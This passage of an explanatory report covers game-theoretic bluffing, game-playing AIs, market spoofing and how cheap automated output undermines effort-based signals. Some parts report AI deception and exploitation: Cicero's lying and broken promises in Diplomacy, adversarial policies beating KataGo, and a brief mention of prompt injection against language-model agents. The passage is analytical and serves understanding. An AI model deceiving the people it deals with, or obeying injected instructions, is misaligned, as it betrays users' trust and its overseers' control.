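where the minimum is over every strategy τ that an opponent could use. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. Exploitability is different from strength in the usual sense, because a player who beats everybody at the club may still lose badly to someone who has found the right counter-strategy.

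### How often to bluff

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that the best strategy in a simplified form of poker includes bluffing, as Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don't Always Use It* recounts. An even simpler version shows how much bluffing is right. One player has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one and may bet. The opponent has a middling hand that beats only the worthless one, and must respond to a bet by calling (matching the bet and comparing cards) or folding (giving up the pot).

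Suppose the pot holds *p*, the bet is *b*, and a share *x* of the bets are bluffs. Calling wins p + b against a bluff and loses *b* otherwise, so on average it earns

x(p + b) − (1 − x)b.

If this is positive, the opponent can profit by always calling, and if it is negative, by always folding. The bettor gives the opponent nothing to exploit only when it is zero, which means

x = b/(p + 2b).

A third of bets should be bluffs when the bet is the size of the pot, and a quarter when it is half the pot.

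For example, suppose the pot and the bet are both $100, and the bettor has an unbeatable hand half the time. If the bettor bets all the unbeatable hands and half the worthless ones, a third of the bets are bluffs. This is the right proportion, and the bettor makes $75 a hand on average whether the opponent calls or folds. A bettor who never bluffs makes only $50 against an opponent who always folds, and one who bluffs with every worthless hand makes only $50 against an opponent who always calls, so an opponent can exploit either bettor for $25 a hand.

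Neither player needs to see the other's face to follow this strategy. A bettor whose hands tremble during a bluff will still lose money to someone who notices, but a program has no physical tells.

### Learning from regret

Real poker has far too many situations to solve this way. In Texas hold'em, each player has one of 1,326 possible private hands, and how to play one of them depends on how the player would have played the others. Programs can approach an equilibrium through regret minimisation, which works roughly as follows:

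1. The program plays a round against a copy of itself.
2. For each option it had, it calculates how much more that option would have earned than the one it chose. This is the option's regret, which it adds to a running total.
3. In the next round, it chooses among the options with positive totals, in proportion to those totals.
4. After many rounds, it averages the strategies it has used.

In rock-paper-scissors, a program that plays rock against paper loses and scores −1. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won, so their regrets are 1 and 2. In the next round, the program plays paper with probability one third and scissors with probability two thirds. Its opponent, a copy of the program, soon shifts towards rock because of its own regrets. The two strategies keep cycling in response to each other, but their averages over many rounds approach one third for each option.

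The averages work because low regret means no fixed plan would have done much better. If each program's average regret is at most ε, neither side can gain more than 2ε by switching from its average strategy. In 2007, Martin Zinkevich and colleagues extended the method to games with many successive decisions, such as poker. Their version, counterfactual regret minimisation, keeps separate regret totals for each decision and gives more weight to situations that the cards and the opponent's choices are likely to produce.

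### Libratus and Pluribus

By 2015, researchers had a program that played a two-player form of hold'em with fixed bet sizes almost perfectly. The no-limit form, in which players can bet any amount, is much harder. In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played about 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four professionals and finished roughly $1.8 million ahead in chips. The professionals compared notes in the evenings to look for weaknesses. Overnight, Libratus computed better replies to the bet sizes they had used, so a weakness they found one day might be fixed the next.

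Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em over 10,000 hands in 2019. It won even though an equilibrium strategy offers less protection in that game, since two opponents can hurt a third player who keeps to one.

A program that beats professionals can still be easy to exploit. In 2017 Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling used a fairly simple method to find counter-strategies against several no-limit poker programs then in use. The programs lost heavily to these counter-strategies, which good players had never found.

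### Professionals with solvers

Soon anyone with a few hundred dollars could buy a solver, a program that calculates near-equilibrium play for almost any poker situation. Professionals memorise its recommendations for common situations and try to draw general lessons from the rest. "The game went from being this fuzzy art to a hard science," the former professional Liv Boeree told Scientific American. She said players who rejected solvers mostly got left behind.

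Solvers confirmed some of the old advice and contradicted some. Experts used to consider "donk betting", in which a player who only called in one round of betting opens the next, a beginner's mistake, but programs do it successfully. Programs also play many hands that experts would have folded.

Professionals still depart from the solver's advice when they see an opponent making mistakes. In the $100 example, an opponent who notices that the bettor never bluffs can fold every time and save $25 a hand. But if the bettor notices this and starts bluffing with every worthless hand, always folding costs $25 a hand more than equilibrium play. Igor Kurganov, another former professional, warns that anyone who adjusts to exploit a mistake becomes exploitable too. Some teachers therefore advise starting a tournament close to equilibrium and exploiting opponents only after watching them for a while.

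Reading opponents still matters, but it now largely means noticing how they depart from a strategy both sides have studied. By this report's test, the task has changed qualitatively for professionals. A player who relied on intuition and skill at spotting nerves could once reach the top, but Boeree thinks such a player would now be "eaten alive" at high stakes. The change has not driven people away, and the World Series of Poker drew a record number of players in 2023.

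Solvers have also made cheating easier online. Card Player, a trade magazine, describes real-time assistance, in which a player consults a solver during a hand, as a threat to the integrity of the game. Newer tools make this more tempting. GTO Wizard AI, released in mid-2023, lets users set the stacks and likely hands instead of looking up situations solved in advance. Cheating may be even harder to prove than in chess, because a solver often recommends mixing several actions at random, and an honest professional may have memorised the same mixture. Only the poker sites have full records of play, so outsiders can't easily tell how common cheating is.

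### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. The pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in hold'em, so the methods that worked in poker are far too slow. DeepNash, the first program to play at the level of human experts, learned an approximate equilibrium through self-play without searching ahead, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it ranked third on the online platform Gravon.

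Guinness reports in *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego* that DeepNash bluffed, although its creators thought "bluff" might refer to a mental state the program could not have. The arithmetic of poker supports their caution, because the right share of bluffs can be calculated without considering what either player believes.

The first superhuman result came in 2025 from Ataraxos, a program that cost a few thousand dollars to train (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). One of its neural networks learns from self-play to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos draws likely arrangements from this network, plays out possible moves against each, and shifts its choice towards the moves that did well.

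Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had time and reason to look for a weakness, because the games were spread over three weeks, he knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he earned an extra $100 for each win. If he found one, he wasn't able to use it often. But another program could search for weaknesses far more extensively than he could in 20 games, so the match doesn't measure how exploitable Ataraxos is.

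Programs for such games are also taking less computing power to make. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play Generals.io, an online war game in which players see only part of the map. Training took seven days on four graphics processors. The program beat one of the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and the other 32 to 18.

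### Winning at Diplomacy

In poker and Stratego, players can mislead each other only through their moves, but in Diplomacy they can also do it by talking. Seven players, each representing a European power before the First World War, compete for a majority of 34 supply centres. They negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time, and nothing binds them to their promises. All seven start out about equally strong, so they need allies to get ahead and usually have to betray them to win.

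In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program. The planner chose Cicero's moves and predicted the other players' moves, and the language model wrote messages to suit the plan. Meta entered it in 40 games of an online league against 82 people, who did not know one player was a program. Cicero sent about 130 messages a game. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than once.

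*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Cicero had learned to negotiate, as many people had concluded, by running 24 more games in which the players were told that programs were taking part. Cicero won 20 of them, though its copies filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. Its advantage also varied by country. When playing Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, compared with 1.0 for people, but the two were nearly level when playing Italy.

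To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of negotiation, and they recorded Cicero's plans too. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if a player made a suggested move that had not been in the player's original plan. A program compared the messages with the moves and looked for broken promises.

| Sender | Receiver | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken promise |
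|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person | Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero | Person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People were about twice as persuasive as Cicero when dealing with other people. The figures for broken promises are less reliable because only about half the cases the program flagged were real.

In a separate experiment, Wongkamjan and colleagues had Cicero play 180 games against copies of itself, with three of the seven copies able to send messages. Some sent full messages, others only messages about moves, and others random messages from old games. The best kind of message gained about 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, though the true difference could easily be zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. But copies of one program may anticipate each other well enough without talking, so this experiment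 doesn't show that messages to people were useless.

Cicero's reputation may also have made it less persuasive. People got better at spotting it as a game went on. They marked 14.4 per cent of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of those from other people, although it seems to have broken fewer promises than they did. They also lied to it more, in about 5 per cent of their messages to it and 2 per cent of those to people. Players in Meta's league weren't warned about Cicero and may have trusted it more. In a fairer test, Cicero would play people who didn't know about it, with its messages switched off in half the games.

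Even so, the evidence suggests that Cicero wins mainly through tactics. It captured supply centres, which is the goal of the game, but relied much less on building alliances than a top human player does. A similar record at Diplomacy may therefore not show that a player is a good negotiator. Whether Cicero has done the same task as a human player depends on how the task is described. It has done the task of winning, but has mostly bypassed the task of gaining people's trust and choosing the right moment to betray them, which is why many people enjoy the game.

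We should not overrate talk among people either. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, labelled the tactics in messages from a large collection of human games. All eight tactics were weakly correlated with gains in supply centres. The strongest correlation, for discussing specific moves, was 0.24, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in gains. Some of that correlation may arise because players who are doing well have more people to talk to. Language models used a different mix of tactics from people, though training on human games brought them closer.

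Later programs such as Richelieu and DipLLM still needed some special training for Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) showed that general-purpose language models can play without it. Each tested model played France 20 times against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally scored higher, though 6 to 14 per cent of the orders were invalid. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with other players while its army grew. It clearly beat Kimi-K2, another strong model, in games without messages, but its lead in games with messages was too small to be conclusive. Duffy and colleagues suspect that friendly relations made o3 reluctant to attack its allies. All the opponents were programs, so we can't tell from the scores how these models, now more than a year old, would do against people.

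### A trick that beats superhuman Go programs

A program with fixed settings won't adjust after losing to a trick, whereas a person probably would. An attacker with a copy of the program can play against it in private as many times as necessary. Chess professionals prepare this way against human opponents' favourite openings, but people can change their openings. A trick that works against one copy of a program should also work against the others.

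In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. It learned by playing a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and it could predict that copy's replies. Training it took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. The program won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72 per cent even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

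The attacker loses at Go to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in normal play. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Most amateurs would see the danger and save the stones.

This result puts a lower limit on KataGo's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players alternate colours, equilibrium play guarantees an average of 0.5. KataGo scores about 0.03 against the attacker, so its exploitability is at least about 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5. By this measure, KataGo is close to the worst possible player, even though no unaided professional could match it in ordinary play.

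People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the attacker's games and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo player on a public server. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat anyone. Others have used the trick against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. KataGo had been public since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness until a program found it.

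Self-play probably allowed the weakness to survive. KataGo's opponent in training was KataGo, which had the same blind spot and so never punished it.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the trick was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) then trained new attackers against the improved versions and against two defences of their own. For the first defence, they trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type used in language models.

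| Defending program | Positions searched per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers used versions of the ring. A fifth used a new trick. KataGo pointlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing. This attacker won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version, but only when KataGo searched fairly little.

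The defences made successful attacks harder to find, though an attacker with enough computing can still find them. Defending against a fixed attack takes little computing, and most of the new attackers won less often than the first one had. In the nine-round contest, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Another attacker trained against the final defender won 81 per cent of games when the defender searched 512 positions but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096.

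Tseng and colleagues suggest trying methods like DeepNash's, which aim directly at an equilibrium, or letting the program keep learning while people attack it. Continued learning would give it some of a human player's protection, because a trick might work only a few times.

The weakness has changed how Go programs fail, but it hardly matters to most users. A professional who studies with KataGo, for example, doesn't usually build rings to confuse it. The weakness matters much more where someone can make money by exploiting it.

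### Fake orders

A trader who sees many more orders to sell than to buy has reason to expect the price to fall. Spoofing exploits this expectation. The spoofer places large orders, waits for others to react, trades at the distorted price and cancels the large orders before anyone can accept them.

The London trader Navinder Sarao did this for years with E-mini futures. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes one of his programs, which usually placed four to six very large sell orders at successive prices, starting at least three or four price steps above the best offer. When the market moved, the program moved the orders too, to keep them from being filled.

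On the day of the Flash Crash, the program ran for almost four and a half hours and changed its orders more than 81,000 times, about five times a second, but only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth between $170 million and more than $200 million and made up 20 to 29 per cent of sell orders in the book. Sarao cancelled them about five minutes before the price hit bottom, so they can't have directly caused the last part of the fall, though he admitted they contributed to the imbalance. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million.

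To see how such orders could mislead a program, suppose it measures pressure on the price by

(B − S)/(B + S),

where *B* and *S* are the numbers of contracts in the book's buy and sell orders. With 1,000 of each, the result is 0. If a spoofer adds 333 sell contracts, a quarter of the new total, it becomes −0.14, and a program that sells on negative values starts selling. The spoofer can then buy cheaply and cancel.

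A spoof is like a bluff that opponents can hardly ever call. In poker, players limit their bluffing because they can lose the bet. Sarao kept his orders several steps away from the best price, so he risked very little, which makes bluffing all the time profitable. If everyone did this, traders would learn almost nothing from the order book. The risk therefore has to come from the law, and Congress explicitly prohibited spoofing in 2010, two months after the crash.

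Spoofing doesn't require programs on either side. Sarao placed some of his fake orders by hand, and so did traders at JPMorgan, which agreed in 2020 to pay $920 million over spoofing in metals and government bonds. The CFTC's account doesn't identify who reacted to Sarao's orders, so we can't tell how many of his victims were programs.

### False news

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 companies lost about $136 billion in value within minutes and regained it almost as quickly. Many observers blamed programs that scan the news for alarming words. Given the speed of the fall, they were probably right at least in part, but people were reading the same post and may have sold too.

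Programs and people sometimes spread an error together without anyone intending to deceive, as happened in September 2008. Google's news service picked up an undated article about United Airlines' 2002 bankruptcy and presented it as new. An employee of an investment newsletter then sent the story to traders through Bloomberg, and United's shares fell from about $12 to $3 before the exchange stopped trading in the stock.

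False news moved markets long before programs could read it. In February 1814 a man in an officer's uniform arrived in Dover and announced that Napoleon was dead. Accomplices drove through London celebrating the victory, the price of government debt rose, and the conspirators sold theirs. By the afternoon no official confirmation had come, and the price fell back.

The false post of 2013 was much like the fraud of 1814, but took minutes instead of hours. A bigger change is that manipulators can now repeat a trick many times. The 1814 conspirators needed a costume, horses and several accomplices for a trick that was unlikely to work twice on the same people. Sarao tried to manipulate the E-mini tens of thousands of times in five years. A program that reacts to fake orders will keep doing so until its owner changes it, and the owner may not know why it is losing money.

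A deception also no longer has to convince a person. It only needs an input that the program handles badly, however odd that input looks to people. A human trader who watched Sarao's sell orders move away whenever the price came near might well have become suspicious, just as an amateur Go player sees the ring closing. Language models that act for their users face a similar danger from hostile instructions in the material they read, and *AutoDojo* (2026) points out that attackers can adapt to whatever defence is in place.

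A trading firm could protect its program by having it ignore orders several steps from the best price. But most of those orders are probably genuine, so ignoring them would make the program's forecasts worse. The firm has the same choice as Kurganov's poker player, who can make more money by reacting to opponents but gives them a way to profit from those reactions.

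## Cheap output and the limits that depended on human effort

Navinder Sarao's fake orders misled other traders because large orders had usually meant that somebody wanted to trade, and he could place thousands of fake ones for almost nothing. Many arrangements outside markets also depend on some activity being laborious, though hardly anyone says so. For example, police can't follow everybody because following people takes so much work, and a carefully written application suggests a careful applicant because writing one takes effort. Automation can disrupt these arrangements just by making the activity easy, even if the machine does it no better than people did.

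In the economists' task model, a fall in cost determines whether people or machines do the work. In the cases below, it also changes how much work gets done, and the people most affected often did not choose to automate.

### Following a suspect for 36 cents an hour

American police have long been free to watch where people drive. In the 1980s, in a case about a hidden radio beeper, the Supreme Court held that drivers could not reasonably expect privacy on public roads. Most drivers lost little privacy as a result, because the police had the resources to follow very few of them.

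*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates the cost of following a suspect. Secret pursuit takes about five FBI agents, each costing about $50 an hour, so that one of them can pick up the trail whichever way the suspect turns. A beeper cuts the team to two agents in one car. A GPS tracker reports the car's position by itself, so agents only have to install and remove it. Phone companies can locate a customer's phone without any agents in the field.

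| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $275.00 | $275.00 | $184,800 |
| Beeper and one car | $113.33 | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $10.00 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone company (T-Mobile) | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone company (Sprint) | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

The $240 for GPS covers four hours of agents' time and a $40 monthly fee. The police pay it whether they track the car for a day or four weeks, so they have no financial reason to stop early. For the price of following one suspect with five cars for four weeks, they could track 770 suspects by GPS. The estimates leave out equipment and the time officers spend studying the results, and including these would narrow the gap.

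Long surveillance was so expensive that the police had to save it for serious cases, although no law required this. The legal scholar Harry Surden calls such practical barriers "structural" privacy rights, and argues that lawmakers can add legal protection when technology removes them. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned similarly in *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which the government had tracked a man's car by GPS for 28 days. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Five of the nine justices thought tracking someone for so long invaded their privacy, but the Court decided the case on the narrower ground that the police had attached a device to the man's car.

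Bankston and Soltani propose a rule for such cases. A new technique would violate a reasonable expectation of privacy if it cost no more than a tenth as much as the old one. The beeper would be acceptable, because following someone with five cars costs only about 2.6 times as much as using a beeper. GPS would not, because a beeper costs almost 300 times as much as GPS over four weeks. They admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. A more serious problem is that they compare each technique only with the generation before it. Two generations that each made tracking eight times cheaper would both be acceptable, though together they would make it 64 times cheaper.

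In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court considered location records that phone companies already keep. A mobile phone regularly connects to nearby antennas, which leaves a record of roughly where it was and when. According to Justia's page on the case, the government used these records to reconstruct 127 days of a robbery suspect's movements and to place his phone near four robberies when they happened. Prosecutors had court orders, but the law they used required only reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant, a lower standard than the "probable cause" needed for a warrant. As McCubbin (2018) explains in *Summary*, the Court held that police must get a warrant for such records.

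Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the majority opinion, noted how cheap and easy this tracking was compared with older methods. He also stressed that it can show where people were in the past. The police could not have followed Carpenter by car before they suspected him, whatever their budget. With phone records, they can pick a suspect first and then look up where he was months earlier. By this report's test, this is a qualitative change in the work of tracking, because the police no longer have to decide in advance whom to follow, and the skill of following a car unnoticed no longer matters much.

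The *Carpenter* ruling is narrow, as O'Rourke points out in *SCOTUS Issues Landmark Decision on Cell Phone Location Information*. The Court adopted no cost test and did not question ordinary security cameras. Cameras invade privacy less when somebody has to watch the footage, but software can now search it for a particular person or car. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* argues that the reasoning in *Jones* and *Carpenter* subjects such searches to the same constitutional limits, though it concedes that existing precedent does not settle the question.

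### When a tailored application stops meaning anything

An employer can't see directly how good an applicant is, but can see whether the application shows close attention to the job. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 when effort of this kind is informative. Let *B* be what a tailored letter is worth to the applicant who sends it, which is the increase in the chance of getting the job times the value of the job. The letter separates good applicants from weak ones if

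c_good < B < c_weak,

where each *c* is the cost of writing it. Good applicants then find the effort worth its cost, and weak ones don't.

Suppose a job is worth $200 to whoever gets it, and a tailored letter raises an applicant's chance of getting it by 2.5 percentage points, so the letter's expected benefit, *B*, is $5. Writing the letter costs a good applicant $3 in time and effort and a weak one $8, so only good applicants write one. If 20 of 100 applicants are good, the employer receives 20 tailored letters and gets a good worker by hiring anyone who sent one.

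Now suppose a writing tool cuts everyone's costs by 40 per cent, to $1.80 and $4.80. Both costs are now below $5, so all 100 applicants send a tailored letter, and an employer who picks one at random gets a good worker one time in five. This happens even though the weak applicants' costs are still more than two and a half times as high. With a cut of 35 per cent, their costs would have stayed above $5, and the employer's choice would have been as reliable as before.

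The employer could ask for two such letters, which would cost strong applicants $3.60 and weak ones $9.60, and so separate them again. But if the tool cuts costs by 99 per cent, to 3 cents and 8 cents a letter, the employer would have to ask each applicant for 63 letters to deter the weak ones, and would then have to read them.

Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this idea in *Making Talk Cheap* on Freelancer.com, where people apply for small coding jobs by submitting a price and a short proposal, similar to a cover letter. Prices in their sample ranged from $30 to $250. They used a language model to score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how well it fitted the job, and used clicks to estimate how long the applicant had spent on it.

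Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, applicants spent an average of about a minute and a half on each proposal. When the same person spent longer, the proposal was usually better tailored to the job. Applicants who spent longer and won the job were also more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. Employers evidently noticed the tailoring, since a tailoring score one standard deviation higher helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by $26.

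In April 2023 the site introduced its own tool for writing proposals. Proposals written with it later scored 11.9 on average for tailoring, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Employers came to give tailoring much less weight. A three-point advantage had raised an applicant's chance of being hired by 30 to 40 per cent, but now raised it by about 10 per cent. Scores varied more than before, so the proposals had not all become alike. But among those written with the tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time to write.

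Time spent on the application still predicted whether a job would end with a five-star rating about as well as it had before. Careful applicants were still the better choice, but employers could no longer recognise them by their proposals.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated the earlier market without written proposals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often, partly because able workers tended to need higher pay and so did worse when only price counted. These simulated effects are probably larger than the actual changes in hiring so far, because real employers still gave proposals some weight. The overall loss in the simulation was small, at about 1 per cent of the total benefit to workers and employers, because employers paid less for the less able workers they hired.

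### More code than people can review

Readers of job applications can stop relying on proposals and look for other evidence. A software company can't ignore its own code so easily, because it has to run that code.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

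| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| All pull requests (before = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| People reviewing (before = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI program | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to deal with. People commented on more changes than before, although these made up a smaller share of the total. For every 39 changes they commented on before, they commented on about 65 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

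Not all of the doubling is due to AI. When He et al. compared each developer only with coworkers in the same months, their main estimate was a 46 per cent increase at the level of use reached by April 2026. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting the tools at 14 to 18 per cent, and neither could clearly rule out zero. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

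Thinner review did not cause an obvious drop in quality. Developers reversed no more of their changes than before, as a share of the total, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. These measures can miss faults that appear slowly and code that works but is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit, with unlimited access to AI tools and plenty of new code. In code begun before 2022, the gain was small and might have been due to chance. He et al. therefore regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

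AI reviewers take over some checking but also create some. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 89 per cent of developers said they checked whether an AI program's review comments were valid, and developers who used AI for reviewing still faced the problem of volume.

Evidence on how much people review AI-assisted code is mixed in open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI developers' public projects and found that the share of changes people reviewed was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes than for others. The gap disappeared when the analysis accounted for who made each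 change, so a few prolific AI users may have caused it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code.

Software also has to reach people who want it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers who had adopted every kind of AI tool, including agents that work unattended, made 180 per cent more commits (saved batches of changes) than they would have otherwise. They worked on 50 per cent more projects but published only 30 per cent more releases, the finished versions that users install. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose somewhat, but total use of new apps did not.

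Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by how poorly extra code substitutes for the human work that comes after it. Their estimate of this substitutability, an elasticity of 0.25, can be put into a simple formula:

Y = (½·A⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Here *A* is the amount of code, *H* is the human effort of reviewing and releasing it, and both start at 1. The equal weights are illustrative, and the paper's own model has several stages. Doubling the code without adding human effort raises finished output *Y* by 21 per cent, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent. Doubling both code and human effort doubles the output.

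A company with more code than it can review can delay releases or review less. The company that He and colleagues studied mostly reviewed less. Demirer and colleagues can't tell how much of the shortfall is due to reviewing, or whether people ignored the new apps because they were poor or because they were hard to find. But the amount of code a team writes has clearly become a less reliable measure of how much useful software it produces.

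### 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. At one manuscript a week, a specialist would need about 15 years to check them all. That rate is optimistic, since mathematicians often need months or years to accept a major result.

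OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it had found the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts detected the error.

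Computers can do some of the checking. Mathematicians can write a proof in the programming language Lean so that a computer can verify each step. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof by late November. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but he was worried about those without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae.

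Mathematics is unusual because formal proof may make checking a result nearly as easy as producing it. OpenAI said in September that its model took about 88 hours to find a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 hours to formalise and verify it (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*).

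Even then, a person has to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the intended theorem and judge whether the theorem is new or important. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, ten results whose solutions cost about $2,000 in total to find. Scientific American reported that experts who read one of them found that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which OpenAI's announcement had not acknowledged.

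A proof is just as valid when it takes little effort to produce, whereas a cover letter loses some of its value. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, called the October release the start of a new era. But mathematicians lost a rough way to decide what to read. A long manuscript used to mean that somebody had thought the problem worth months of work and was willing to defend the answer. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that if a stranger had emailed him some of OpenAI's texts, he would probably have deleted them, which could have meant discarding a correct proof.

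### Reports of security flaws

The people who maintain free software have a harder problem than mathematicians, because they can't safely leave a report unread. Anyone can report a security flaw, and some projects pay a reward, called a bug bounty, for reports that turn out to be true. Finding a flaw and describing it convincingly used to take skill and time, which kept the number of bad reports manageable.

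Language models made it easy to write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, complained repeatedly in 2025 about the time his small team was wasting on such reports. In January 2026 the project stopped paying bounties. Under the signalling condition, this might help because the project couldn't increase the effort needed to write a bad report, but it could lower *B*, the reward the sender hoped for.

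Ending the payments may also discourage people who find real flaws, and the same technology has become good at finding them. In the autumn of 2025, Stenberg praised a researcher who had sent him a long list of real, mostly minor flaws in curl found with AI tools.

More accurate reports can still mean more work. Suppose a project gets 20 reports a month, one of them real, and needs an hour to check each report and ten hours to fix each flaw, for a total of 30 hours a month. If better tools then bring 40 reports a month, half of them real, the project needs 40 hours for checking and 200 for fixing, which is more than one person can do. The program will be safer once the repairs are finished. Until then, an attacker with similar tools may find the same flaws, so the project can't safely ignore the reports. The limiting step has moved again, from checking reports to fixing flaws, and a company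 that donates reports but not repairs may do little for the project.

### Do institutions need people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this kind of argument to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to operate. If so, the cost and scarcity of human work help keep these systems serving people, as well as protecting privacy and the quality of code.

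People restrain institutions through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy. Institutions are also restrained by their need for human work. An employer has to treat workers well enough that they stay. A government depends on taxes from people's wages, and on officials and soldiers who may refuse an order they find outrageous.

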